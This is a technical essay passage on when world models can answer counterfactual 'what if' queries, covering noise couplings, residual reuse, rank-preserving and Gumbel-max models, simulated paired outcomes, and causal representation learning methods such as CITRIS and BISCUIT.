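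Reporting the full range gets harder as the number of actions grows. With yes-or-no outcomes, each extra action doubles the number of event types, so 40 actions produce about 1.1 trillion. Rovai proposes an approximation that tracks only pairs of actions and needs 820 numbers in this case. Its intervals are never too narrow, but they may be wider than necessary.

Another option is to choose a coupling openly. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates a model into the effects of actions, which experiments can usually test, and a counterfactual assumption, which it calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". An analyst can then change the assumption without changing any experimental prediction. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) is more cautious. Its method generates outcomes that have the right overall distribution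 for a chosen action, and the paper states that these are not counterfactuals for individual cases. Developers of many world models could describe their "what if" videos in the same way.

### Would observing everything be enough?

The counterfactual may be undetermined only because the recordings lack detail. The world follows physical laws, and a powerful predictor that observed everything in enough detail would predict best by learning them. It could then simulate any past event with a different action, so it would have learned to answer counterfactual queries just by learning to predict.

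The relabelling theorem doesn't rule out answering counterfactual queries when the recorded state includes everything that affects the outcome. The next state is then F(s, a), and there is no noise to relabel. Every event with the same state and action has the same outcome, so the counterfactual query becomes an interventional one, which we can answer from a log with good coverage. This holds for board games, and for deterministic video games if the log contains the full game state. It also holds for programs that use random numbers, if the log includes those numbers and the action doesn't change them.

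Recordings of the physical world rarely include everything that affects an outcome. A camera doesn't record friction, wind or motor wear. Some of these influences persist, and a model may be able to infer them from earlier observations. For example, two earlier pushes of a block provide evidence about the block's weight. Other disturbances are new at every step, and even a complete record of the past doesn't reveal them. In the simulations in *Counterfactual World Models*, a predictor that was given the simulator and its full state, but not the new disturbance, explained only about half of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. The researchers chose the size of the disturbances to produce roughly this result, so it doesn't indicate how large such disturbances are in practice.

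Observations can help even when they are incomplete. Suppose that, given everything recorded, the outcomes under a' have a standard deviation of σ. If we predict their average, our typical error is σ, whatever the coupling. For example, if instruments measured the river's current well enough to leave an uncertainty of only 10 centimetres in the outcome, the interventional answer would usually be within about 10 centimetres of the counterfactual one, and the coupling would hardly matter.

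Better records can also narrow the bounds when much randomness remains. Suppose a driver on the icy road didn't brake and crashed, and we want to know whether braking would have prevented the crash. Drivers who choose not to brake crash 17% of the time, and they would crash 9.5% of the time if the car braked for them. These rates alone put the probability that braking would have prevented the crash between 44% and 100%. Logging an ice sensor's reading on every trip narrows the range to between 44% and 82%, even before we check the reading for this trip. The upper bound falls because half of all cars on ice crash even when they brake, which limits how many of the crashes braking could have prevented.

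But extra measurements help directly only if they describe things the action wouldn't have changed. A log of wheel slip is very informative about a crash, but braking would have changed the slip, so a model can't reuse the recorded value when it imagines the same event with braking. It has to predict a new value, and that prediction has its own coupling problem.

The argument about powerful predictors also has a gap. Even if a predictor covers every possible law of nature, some of those laws make identical predictions about everything it can record, so it has to select among them on other grounds, such as simplicity. Simplicity may well rule out strange eddies, but it offers little help with U and 1 − U, which are about equally simple. If the predictor selects the wrong law, more recordings of the same kind won't correct it. Recordings of the steps leading to the outcome might, because laws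 that predict the same outcome may predict different steps.

Full observation is therefore realistic for games and other software, and for some short movements of well-instrumented machines, but much less so for driving video or robots handling objects. In a collision, for example, a difference too small for a camera to detect can determine where the objects end up, so σ can become large within a few frames.

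### Experiments that reach some counterfactuals

Ordinary experiments determine some quantities that involve more than one version of the same event. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) studies which ones can be calculated from the results of all possible interventions. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample from directly, and calls these distributions realizable.

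The car that randomly overrides its driver is one way to do this. It directly measures how often drivers who chose not to brake would have crashed if they had braked, which is the rate of 0.095 used above. This rate is already counterfactual, because it combines the choice a driver made with the outcome of a different one. With only two actions, we could also calculate it from ordinary recordings and a randomised trial. When every driver is made to brake, the crash rate is 0.275. This is the average of 0.455 for the half who would have braked anyway and the unknown rate for the other half, so subtraction gives 0.095. With three or more actions, this subtraction no longer works, and the override experiment provides information that the recordings and the trial may not.

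A more elaborate version changes the action for only some of its effects. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an automated system that issues speeding tickets from traffic video. A car's colour might influence the system directly, and it might also influence the car's speed if other road users react to a red car. After a red car has been filmed, an auditor can edit the video to make the car blue. The system then responds to a blue car, but the speed is still that of the red one. This measures the direct effect of colour on ticketing, even if unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both speed and tickets.

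In Rovai's example, the sign of such a direct effect was undetermined. The right experiment could settle it, but only if the experimenter can change what one mechanism receives without affecting the others. In the ticketing system, editing the video makes this possible. It isn't possible when a gripper hits a block, because the block responds to the actual force.

Some quantities can't be determined even with every such experiment available. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that an experiment can't produce two conflicting versions of the same variable in a single event. To learn how often braking would have turned a crash into a safe trip, we would need the result of each trip both with and without braking.

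Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that combining the results of several experiments does not get around this if the variables have finitely many values and nothing is assumed beyond which variables affect which and which share hidden causes. Under those conditions, observations and experiments can identify a quantity only if it is realizable in principle. They consider the probability that another action would have led to a different outcome, given the action taken and the outcome observed. This probability is not realizable when hidden causes may affect both the action and the outcome. A world model would have to give this probability to answer a counterfactual query after a crash.

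These experiments can still narrow the bounds enough to change a decision. In a simulated example, a programme must decide who should receive counselling for addiction. It assigns a value to each type of participant, such as those whom counselling would help and those whom it would harm, so the average benefit depends on the coupling. With ordinary observations and experiments, the estimated benefit of counselling everyone was between −1.3 and 1.6, which doesn't settle whether to offer it. The researchers then recorded, before randomising the counselling, whether each participant would otherwise have had it. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would have gone without it, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have had it anyway, so the best policy was to counsel only the first group.

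## Which extra assumptions or data make the counterfactual computable?

Suppose that in a long log, outcomes under action a follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and outcomes under action a' follow one with mean 14 and standard deviation 4. In one event, somebody took action a and the outcome was 8. At least three rules for estimating the outcome under a' look reasonable, and they give different answers.

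| Rule | Reasoning | Outcome under a' |
|---|---|---|
| Residual reuse | The outcome was 2 below the average for a, so it would have been 2 below the average for a' | 12 |
| Equal rank | The outcome was one standard deviation below average, and would have been under a' too | 10 |
| Reversed rank | Whatever lowers the outcome under a raises it under a' | 18 |

Residual reuse is exactly right if the disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome under both actions. Outcomes would then have the same spread under both actions, but in this log the spreads differ, so the assumption is false here. Equal rank and reversed rank both turn the first distribution exactly into the second. They differ only by a relabelling of the noise, so a log of actions and outcomes provides no evidence for one over the other.

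An ordinary fault can produce reversed rank. If a boat's rudder responds too strongly, right rudder takes the boat further right than usual and left rudder takes it further left. When the possible outcomes of each action are ranked from left to right, the boat's outcome is near the top for right rudder and near the bottom for left rudder.

### Additive disturbances

A disturbance is additive if the next state has the form

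s' = m(s, a) + q(s, ε)

The toy river is an example of an additive world, because the current moves the boat 3 metres whatever the rudder does. The function q can be complicated, and several disturbances may have the same effect. For example, either wind or current might have pushed the boat those 3 metres. We don't need to know which did, because the boat's position under the other rudder setting is the same in both cases. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that residual reuse is the only rule that is exact in every additive world.

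Data can refute additivity but can't confirm it. If additivity holds, the outcome distributions of any two actions are shifted copies of each other. The outcomes U and 1 − U from the previous section also meet this condition, but additivity fails there because the effect of switching actions differs between almost any two events.

### Outcomes that keep their rank

When the outcome is a single number, a weaker assumption is enough: a larger disturbance gives a larger outcome under every action. An event at the 90th percentile under a would then have been at the 90th percentile under a'. If F_a(y) is the share of outcomes under a that are at most y, the counterfactual is

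F_a'⁻¹(F_a(y))

This assumption allows the spread to change with the action. For example, it covers location-scale models, in which the action sets both an average and a positive factor that multiplies the disturbance. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show that the assumption identifies the counterfactual if the disturbance is also independent of the action. They prove a similar result for data with hidden confounding if there is an instrument (like the random dashboard light in the braking example) that strongly affects the action and takes at least as many values as there are actions.

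For yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalent of rank preservation is to assume that switching from a to a' never turns a success into a failure. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares rank preservation to an assumption from epidemiology that rules out "defiers", people whose risk of disease would fall if they were exposed to a risk factor. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% for a and 70% for a', the assumption narrows the probability that a' would have succeeded where a failed from 25–100% to 25%.

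We can't refute this assumption from a log of actions and single outcomes, because an increasing function can turn any continuous distribution into any other. Justifying it requires knowing how the disturbance works. The assumption is false for the rudder that responds too strongly.

### Outcomes with several dimensions

A bijective causal model assumes that, for any given state and action, each outcome comes from exactly one disturbance. The continuous rank-preserving models are a special case. But outcomes with two or more dimensions, such as points on a map, have no natural order, so there is no obvious rank to preserve. The previous section used rotations to show that the counterfactual could lie anywhere on a circle. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows that it could even be any point on the map if we allow every smooth invertible model that fits the data.

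The usual way to make the counterfactual computable is to restrict the model to a class in which only one member fits the observed transitions. One such class takes the coordinates in a fixed order and preserves each outcome's rank in them. For a position on a map, it might preserve the north-south rank, then the east-west rank among outcomes with the same north-south position. Many normalising flows, which are invertible generative networks, work this way. Another option is optimal transport, which pairs the outcomes of two actions to minimise the average squared distance between paired outcomes.

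Each class gives a single answer, but that answer varies between classes. With optimal transport, going from action 0 to action 1 and then to action 2 may not give the same result as going directly from 0 to 2. Linking every action to one shared reference distribution removes this inconsistency, but the answer then depends on the reference.

Extra measurements can sometimes test such a choice. Suppose the log in the opening example also includes wind gauge readings, and when the reading is high, the average outcome under a is 11 instead of 10, half a standard deviation higher. At the same reading, the average outcome under a' should be 16 if events keep their rank and 12 if their rank is reversed. We could check which is right using ordinary data with varied actions.

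Braun and colleagues turn this idea into a general test, which uses a candidate model to infer the disturbance in every event. Among events with the same gauge reading, the inferred disturbances must have the same distribution whatever the action. A model that fails this test is wrong. Some wrong models can also pass, but fewer can when the disturbance varies more with the reading. For an outcome with d dimensions, d + 1 sufficiently different distributions of the disturbance are enough to determine the counterfactual completely.

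The test assumes that the gauge reading is related to the disturbance but doesn't affect the outcome. Without this assumption, the pairing of outcomes could differ at each reading, and the ambiguity would return. When a disturbance lasts several steps, a world model's prediction error from the previous step might serve as a gauge, as long as the model's input captures everything else that the previous step changed.

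Braun and colleagues applied the test to an HIV trial that compared one drug with a combination of two, using two kinds of immune cell count as the outcome. The test decisively rejected a model that reflected the outcomes, a two-dimensional version of reversing the rank, which shows that real data can rule out some couplings. However, the test could not distinguish between two popular assumptions, the fixed-order model and optimal transport.

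### Discrete outcomes and the Gumbel-max model

Some world models predict which of several distinct states comes next. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how easily the coupling can change in this setting. In their example, four outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
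| Under a' | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simulator could choose the outcome by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the outcome probabilities, drawing a random point and checking which segment contains it. Suppose action a produced outcome 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point gives outcome 3 under a'. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. Simulators using either order have the right probabilities for both actions.

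Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because switching to a' makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with an assumption called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change from i to j only if switching multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of i. In this example, the counterfactual outcome must then be 2 or 4, but stability alone allows outcome 4 to have any probability from 0 to 1.

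The Gumbel-max model satisfies stability and gives a definite probability for each counterfactual outcome. For each possible outcome, it draws an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The outcome with the largest total occurs. To answer a counterfactual query, we sample sets of random numbers that would have produced the observed outcome, replace the probabilities with those for a', and check which outcome now has the largest total. In the example, this gives outcome 2 with probability 77% and outcome 4 with probability 23%.

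Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities. However, *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) identifies a special class of discrete models in which experiments can verify stability itself.

They used the model to check a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis. Standard estimates from 1,000 recorded episodes were higher for this policy than for the one that had generated the data, although the new policy was worse. The average over the counterfactual episodes was just as optimistic. But in about 10% of the recorded episodes, the patient died and the model predicted that the new policy would have led to discharge from hospital. One of these cases showed the flaw in the policy, which would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose.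 Although the counterfactuals were wrong, they were useful for choosing which cases a doctor should review.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, object that the Gumbel-max model is only one of many that fit the data. They calculate the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities that the data allow, using formulas that are fast even for large problems. To keep the bounds narrow enough to be useful, they assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that, compared with its average probability under the alternative action, the outcome that happened can't be less likely in the counterfactual, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't be more likely. In one of their examples, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of an outcome that could have happened but didn't from 0.6 to 0.65.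 The bounds on that probability run from 0 to 1 without either assumption and narrow to exactly 0.6 with both.

Monotonicity can fail in simple physical systems. Suppose a quay has a left, a middle and a right berth, and the current carries a boat one berth left, one berth right or not at all, with equal probability. A boat that steers for the middle is equally likely to end up in any berth. One that steers for the right berth ends up in the middle a third of the time and in the right berth two thirds of the time, because a wall keeps it there when the current pushes it right. If a boat steered for the middle and landed there, there was no current, so steering right would certainly have taken it to the right berth. Monotonicity limits the probability of that outcome to two thirds, and the Gumbel-max model puts it at one quarter. Both treat the berths as unrelated labels, while the equal-rank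 rule uses their order and gives the correct answer.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) is a later extension whose bounds also allow for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Its method searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough result under every model it considers. This is a sensible standard for an investigation, since a changed drug dose may appear to save a patient only because of a sampling error. But the same caution applies, because all of those models satisfy stability and monotonicity.

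### Why physics can make residual reuse work

For many machines, residual reuse works well without exact additivity. *Counterfactual World Models* applies it to an ordinary world model μ, which predicts the average next state for each action:

estimate of s'(a') = s' + μ(s, a') − μ(s, a)

Here s' is the observed outcome, and the two predictions give the average effect of switching. The method does not retrain the model, use paired data or explicitly infer the disturbance.

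Let Δ be the true change in outcome from switching actions in this event. The correct answer is s' + Δ, while residual reuse with an exact world model gives s' plus the average of Δ across disturbances. Its average squared error is therefore the variance of Δ. The interaction ratio ρ is this error divided by the variance of the outcome under a', which is the error of the best predictor that ignores the observed outcome. Residual reuse is exact if ρ = 0 and worse than ignoring the observed outcome if ρ is above 1.

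In the opening example, let u be the number of standard deviations by which the outcome under a exceeds its average. If events keep their rank, Δ = 4 + 2u, which has a variance of 4, so ρ = 4/16 = 0.25 and residual reuse removes three quarters of the error. If their ranks reverse, Δ = 4 − 6u, which has a variance of 36, so ρ = 36/16 = 2.25 and residual reuse more than doubles the error.

A learned world model's error affects the counterfactual answer only if it differs between the model's two predictions. If the model places the boat a metre too far right under both actions, subtracting one prediction from the other removes the error.

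The reason to expect a small ρ comes from mechanics. Suppose the action and the disturbance act as separate forces or velocities, so that the state changes at the rate

ds/dt = v(s, a) + b(s, ε)

After a short time h, the state is

s + h v(s, a) + h b(s, ε) + terms of order h²

The effects of the action and the disturbance add in the terms proportional to h. They interact only after one has moved the system to a state where the other has a different effect, which takes time.

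For example, a boat might travel at ds/dt = a + ε(1 + s/10), where a is the speed from its engine, ε is the current at the starting point, and the current increases by 10% of its starting value with each metre. Over one second, raising the engine speed from 0 to 2 metres per second moves the boat 2 metres further in still water and about 2.1 metres further if the current starts at 1 metre per second. Over a tenth of a second, it moves the boat 20 centimetres further in still water and about 20.1 centimetres further with the current. The interaction, which is the difference between the still-water and current figures, therefore falls about a hundredfold, from 10 centimetres to a millimetre, while the distance that the current alone would carry the boat falls only about tenfold, from roughly a metre to 10 centimetres. Since ρ compares the squares of these two distances, it also falls about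 a hundredfold.

This argument replaces an assumption about outcomes with an assumption about where the disturbance enters, which an engineer may be able to judge. Smoothness alone isn't enough. A worn motor that delivers only part of each command has a smooth effect, but the wear multiplies the action. The interaction then shrinks only in proportion to h, as the disturbance's effect does, so ρ stays the same however short the step is.

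No other method can guarantee much better accuracy from the same information. Let C limit the size of the second-order terms. The average squared error of residual reuse is then at most 4C²h⁴. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that for any estimator, there is a world within these limits where the error is at least

4C²h⁴ / (1 + C²h²)

If Ch = 0.1, this is only 1% lower than the guarantee for residual reuse. The result holds even if the estimator knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every starting state, action and duration. The proof uses two worlds that have the same outcome distributions but rotate the hidden disturbance in opposite directions. This is a worst-case result, so someone who knows a particular system's mechanism may be able to do better.

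### How well it works in simulation

The researchers tested the method on images from physical simulators. A frozen pretrained network converted each image into features, and a world model learned from ordinary transitions to predict the next features. Another network, trained on simulator labels, converted features into physical quantities such as joint angles and positions, and the researchers applied the correction to these quantities. To score the correction, they reran each event in the simulator with the same disturbance and a different action.

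The table shows how much of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained (R²) with one of the image encoders. The ideal predictor from the previous section had access to the simulator and its full state, but not to the disturbance. Its scores are close to 50% by design.

| Simulator | World model alone | Ideal predictor without the outcome | World model with residual reuse |
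|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | 38% | 49% | 86% |
| Ball in cup | 42% | 51% | 94% |
| Robot arm | 45% | 50% | 96% |
| Liquid transport | 42% | 51% | 95% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8,000 episodes | 31% | 52% | 74% |
| Underwater vehicle, 128,000 episodes | 47% | 52% | 94% |

With three encoders, residual reuse raised scores on the first four simulators from 38–46% to 86–96%. Copying the observed outcome as the answer scored at most 44%. Using the outcome of a different disturbance, with the correction applied to the features, scored at most 6%, so the gain depends on information about the particular event.

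The underwater vehicle needed sixteen times more data to reach 90–94%. Residual reuse would have scored 100% on it with exact average effects, so the shortfall came from the world model's errors about the vehicle's actions. This supports separating the learning error, which more ordinary data can reduce, from the interaction, which it can't.

Labels for the physical quantities also helped. Without them, the researchers applied the correction directly to the image features, and scores on the first four simulators ranged from 73% to 94%.

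The method was also used for hindsight planning, which means finding the action that would have reached a goal in an event that has just happened. The chosen action succeeded in 35–69% of events. A planner with the true simulator, but no access to the outcome, succeeded in 14–23%. One that knew the actual disturbance always succeeded, so the method could still improve. The learned model was imperfect, but with one observed outcome it beat the true simulator without it, although large disturbances make that outcome especially valuable.

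### Where it fails

The clearest failure occurs when a fault multiplies the command. The researchers gradually changed a constant error in the actuators, the motors that carry out commands, into an error proportional to the command. In theory, ρ should rise from 0 to 0.5 halfway through the change and to 2 at the end. In the robot hand, the measured values were 0.03, 0.50 and 2.01. The predicted final value is 2 because the researchers drew both commands at random from a range centred on zero, so the squared difference between them is on average twice the square of either one.

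The learned models showed the same pattern. For the fully proportional fault, residual reuse explained 6–11% of the variance when applied to the features and a negative share when applied to physical quantities. Without using the outcome, the same world models explained 41–42%.

Contact also causes problems for the method. In a simulator where a robot pushes a block, a small disturbance can determine whether the robot touches the block, so switching actions may move the block a long way in one event and not at all in another. For the block's velocity, ρ was between 1.5 and 1.9, even with exact average effects. This limits the method in robotics, because most manipulation requires contact.

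The choice of coordinates matters too. For the underwater vehicle, ρ was 0 for the sine of the pitch angle and 1.67 for its cosine. Near level, the cosine is the same whether the nose tilts slightly up or slightly down, so it doesn't show which way the disturbance pushed. Pixels are even worse coordinates. In a simulation of a boat in a uniform current, ρ was exactly 0 for position but 2.13 for pixel brightness. Adding the difference between two images to a picture of a boat leaves a dark mark in one place and a blurred copy in another, rather than moving the boat. A video model would therefore need to extract positions before using this method.

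A current that varies from place to place causes trouble only when it varies over short distances. When the researchers shrank the eddies from 1,000 boat lengths to 5, ρ stayed below 0.1, but at 1.25 boat lengths it reached 0.49. Making the pattern drift faster had almost no effect, because the boat would meet the same pattern at the same moment under either action.

A longer step is sometimes better. For constant actuator errors in the robot hand, ρ fell from 0.19 after 0.04 seconds to 0.0008 after 0.32 seconds. By then, the hand's controllers had settled at their target positions, where the error simply adds to the command.

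Ordinary data can sometimes show that ρ is large, but not that it is small. If outcomes have standard deviations σ under a and σ' under a', then ρ is at least (σ' − σ)²/σ'². This bound is 0.25 in the opening example, and it would also reveal many proportional faults. But for the outcomes U and 1 − U the bound is 0, while the true ρ is 4. To be confident that ρ is small, we need to know where the disturbance enters, or we need paired outcomes.

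Yang and colleagues propose a version for robots that could in principle handle contact. Their model infers the mass, friction and noise from the event and uses them to predict the outcome of both actions. It then adds the difference between the predictions to the observed outcome, so the effect of switching actions can vary between events. The pairing now depends on the inferred disturbance, which ordinary data don't determine. To constrain it, they add a training objective that requires the model to recover the real outcome after mapping it to a counterfactual one and back. This removes some inconsistent models, but equal rank and reversed rank both pass. In the opening example, equal rank maps 8 to 10 and back to 8, and reversed rank maps 8 to 18 and back to 8.

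### Running the same event twice

The most direct remedy is to observe both outcomes. A simulator can save its state, run one action, restore the state, and run another with the same random numbers. Yang and colleagues plan to train on such pairs by penalising the distance between the model's counterfactual and the simulated one. With enough pairs for the relevant actions, a model can learn the coupling without assumptions about rank or additivity.

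But the pairs reflect the simulator's coupling, which may not be the world's. In Oberst and Sontag's four-outcome example, the two simulators both have perfect probabilities but would produce different pairs from the same random point. Reusing a random seed can also go wrong. If one action causes a collision and the program uses an extra random number to simulate it, every later disturbance may differ between the two runs. Pairs are most trustworthy when each random number represents something physical, such as a gust of wind, and is tied to a particular time or object.

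Counterfactually-guided policy search, the method in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, infers the hidden circumstances of a recorded episode and reruns the episode in a simulator under a different policy. Yang and colleagues note that this requires a correct causal simulator. According to Oberst and Sontag, the paper's experiments used a grid world in which each action has a fixed result. The method therefore had to infer the hidden circumstances, but not how random outcomes under one action correspond to those under another.

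A wrong coupling does less harm in policy search than in an investigation, because a policy chosen for its average reward can be right even if every individual counterfactual is wrong. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactual results over all recorded episodes gives the new policy's true average reward whichever coupling is used, provided the transition probabilities are correct and the recorded episodes are representative. In the opening example, equal rank and reversed rank disagree about almost every event, but both give an average of 14 under a'.

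Pairing also reduces the number of simulations needed to compare two plans. Yang and colleagues calculate the reduction when a planner tests both plans under the same simulated disturbances instead of separate ones. If the plans' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, the planner needs only a tenth as many simulations for the same precision. The difference between the average results is an interventional quantity, so this benefit doesn't depend on the coupling being true.

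### Training on simulated branches

Simulators can also supply many alternative futures from one starting point, though these futures may not share the same disturbance. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use these futures to stop a model from confusing actions whose results look alike. For example, a push may move an object hidden behind a screen without changing the image.

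One method samples 64 action sequences from each starting point. The simulator labels each sequence with where the hidden object ended up, or which part of a maze the agent reached. Training then moves the model's internal predictions for two sequences closer together if they have the same result and further apart if the results differ. The most useful examples are pairs that look similar but end differently.

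Compared with the strongest of five other world models, this raised planning success from 65.1% to 74.6% on pushing a hidden object, and from 67.3% to 78.9% in a maze of similar-looking corridors. In a kitchen task, the share of failures caused by plans the model greatly overrated fell from 18.4% to 9.7%. Without the pairs that look alike but end differently, success fell to 67.5% and 69.1% on the first two tasks, which suggests that those pairs account for most of the gain. However, the other models didn't receive the same labels, which may explain part of the advantage.

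Despite the title, this method answers interventional queries in the sense used here. The model predicts the results of possible actions from the preceding history, without using the outcome of the action actually taken. Zhou and Zhang don't claim that their model identifies counterfactuals. Their results are good evidence that simulated branches improve planning, but not evidence of what would have happened in a particular past event.

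### From the simulator to a real machine

A model trained on simulated pairs can be wrong about a real machine in two ways. It may have the wrong average effects, perhaps because real floors are more slippery than simulated ones. Real recordings with varied, unconfounded actions can reveal this error and help correct it. The model may also have the wrong coupling, which most real recordings can't reveal.

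Suppose the simulator represents motor wear as a constant offset, but real wear weakens every command by the same percentage. In the simulated pairs, switching actions has the same effect whatever the wear, so the model learns to carry the whole residual over to the new action. Residual reuse did worse than ignoring the outcome in this case. The real outcomes would vary more under larger commands, which would be a warning sign. But a simulator that confused equal rank with reversed rank could match the real spreads exactly, so comparing spreads would not reveal the error.

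The evidence for residual reuse and for training on branches comes entirely from simulation. Zhou and Zhang note that a real robot would also need a substitute for the simulator's labels, such as object trackers, touch sensors or human annotation.

When a disturbance lasts, an operator can observe approximate pairs of outcomes on a real machine, one for each of two actions under the same disturbance. A worn motor or an unknown load is still there a minute later, so the operator can try a, return the machine to its starting position, and try a'. Yang and colleagues design their retries to keep the mass and friction inferred from the first attempt, since these persist, and to draw new values for the momentary noise.

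*Counterfactual World Models* reports that reusing the observed residual helped most when the disturbance persisted. When the same fault lasted for three steps, reusing the residual raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, success changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, reusing the residual lowered success by 4–15 points, because the residual then consisted only of the model's errors.

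Repeating action a first would show how good such a pair is likely to be. If two attempts with a end in nearly the same place, the disturbance changes little between attempts, and an attempt with a' comes close to showing what would have happened in the original event. If they end far apart, the attempt with a' is mostly a new event.

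## When do actions reveal the hidden variables behind the images?

The experiments on residual reuse used simulator labels to convert image features into positions and joint angles. A world model trained only on recordings has no such labels and learns its own features. It can predict very well without any single feature representing position, speed or any other physical quantity.

This is a problem only for what-if questions that change part of the state. To ask what would have happened if the car had been going faster, someone has to find whatever represents speed in the model's features and change only that. Asking what would have happened if the driver had braked harder avoids the problem, because it changes an action, which is already a separate input to the model.

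### A mixed state that predicts perfectly

Suppose a car has position p and speed v, and pressing the pedal adds a to its speed. After one second,

p' = p + v
v' = v + a

A model might instead store the sum u = p + v and the difference w = p − v. Its equations are then

u' = 1.5u − 0.5w + a
w' = 0.5u + 0.5w − a

Both versions predict the car's motion equally well because we can always calculate p and v from u and w, so we can't use a prediction test to choose between them.

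But they behave differently when somebody edits them. If the car is at 10 metres and moving at 4 metres per second, then u = 14 and w = 6. Someone who believes that u represents speed, and wants to know what would happen at 6 metres per second, adds 2 to u. The edited state describes a car at 11 metres moving at 5 metres per second, so the edit has moved the car forward and made only half the intended change in speed. The correct edit adds 2 to u and subtracts 2 from w, but finding it requires knowing how the model mixed the variables.

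Mixtures can also be nonlinear. Suppose we plot two independent standard normal variables as points on a plane, then rotate each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This spiral transformation doesn't change the overall distribution, and the two new coordinates are still independent. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a similar spiral as a test case. Other continuous distributions have the same problem, since we can transform each variable to a normal distribution, apply the spiral and reverse the first transformation.

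The spiral illustrates why recovering independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture, a problem called nonlinear independent component analysis, is impossible without further assumptions. The same limit applies to disentanglement, which aims to make each feature represent one factor of variation. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that causal variables are even harder to recover. If one variable influences another, a model can replace both with the independent disturbances behind them and describe the same images without any causal link. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that learning causal variables and their relations from pixels is impossible with observational data alone.

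Transitions contain more information than a collection of separate images, because they show what changed and, if the log includes actions, what somebody did.

### How an action marks a variable

In the car's true coordinates, the pedal appears in the equation for speed but not in the one for position. In the mixed coordinates, it appears in both. We could therefore search for coordinates in which each action changes as few equations as possible.

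The pedal alone isn't enough to identify the car's position p and speed v. If the model stores p and q = p + v instead, the pedal still affects only one equation, even though q isn't speed. A second action that shifts the car along the road without changing its speed would rule out this pair, because it affects both p and q but only one of p and v.

Causal representation learning is the field that tries to recover causal variables from data such as images. It builds on the idea that an intervention changes the mechanism that produces one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The main results differ in how much the learner has to know about the interventions.

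*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the log shows which variables were intervened on at each step, but not the values they were set to. It divides the model's features into one group per causal variable and one group for everything left over. Given the previous state, the prediction for a variable's group can depend on whether that variable was intervened on, but not on interventions on other variables. The theory also assumes that the images determine the state completely and that variables influence each other only from one step to the next.

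Under these assumptions, they prove that the best-fitting model with as much information as possible in the leftover group recovers the "minimal causal variables". Each of these is the part of a variable that its intervention changes. For example, suppose a ball is in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box but keeps its place within the box. The method recovers which box the ball is in and puts its place within the box in the leftover group. The theorem requires that no variable's interventions are completely predictable from another's. If two variables only receive interventions together, or never receive any, they may be impossible to separate.

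In videos of a rendered teapot with changing position, rotation and lighting, the learned groups explained 96–98% of the variance in their own variables and at most 2% in others. The best competing method explained 78% in its own. But *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on a physical system built for the purpose, and CITRIS failed to recover the true variables from either real images or synthetic replacements. The researchers could not determine why. A proof about the best possible model doesn't guarantee that training will find that model.

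*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to know the targets. The log contains an action, such as the position of a robot arm, but not which variables it affects. *BISCUIT* assumes that each action either interacts with a variable or doesn't, so each variable has exactly two mechanisms. The variables must also have distinct interaction patterns, meaning that whether an action interacts with one variable never fully determines whether it interacts with another.

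To see how two mechanisms help, suppose that interacting with either of two variables raises its average from 0 to 1. Depending on the action, the pair of averages is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). Each variable has two possible averages, but their sum has three (0, 1 or 2), and so does their difference (−1, 0 or 1). An on–off switch can't produce three values, so the model can't store the sum and the difference.

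For larger systems, the theorem also requires that interactions either do more than shift a variable's average, or shift it by an amount that depends on the previous state in a different way for each variable. If interactions don't depend on the state, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions can give K variables distinct patterns, which is three actions for three variables and six for eighteen.

In a simulated robot hand environment, BISCUIT explained 97% of the variance in the true variables, while three other methods explained 28–32%. In a simulated kitchen, it explained 96%, while the others explained 48–63%. The researchers also took the features for a burning stove from one kitchen image and put them into another that contained a raw egg. The model produced an image of a raw egg with the stove on, so the edit had changed the stove without changing the egg. This state never occurs in the simulator,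 where eggs cook instantly.

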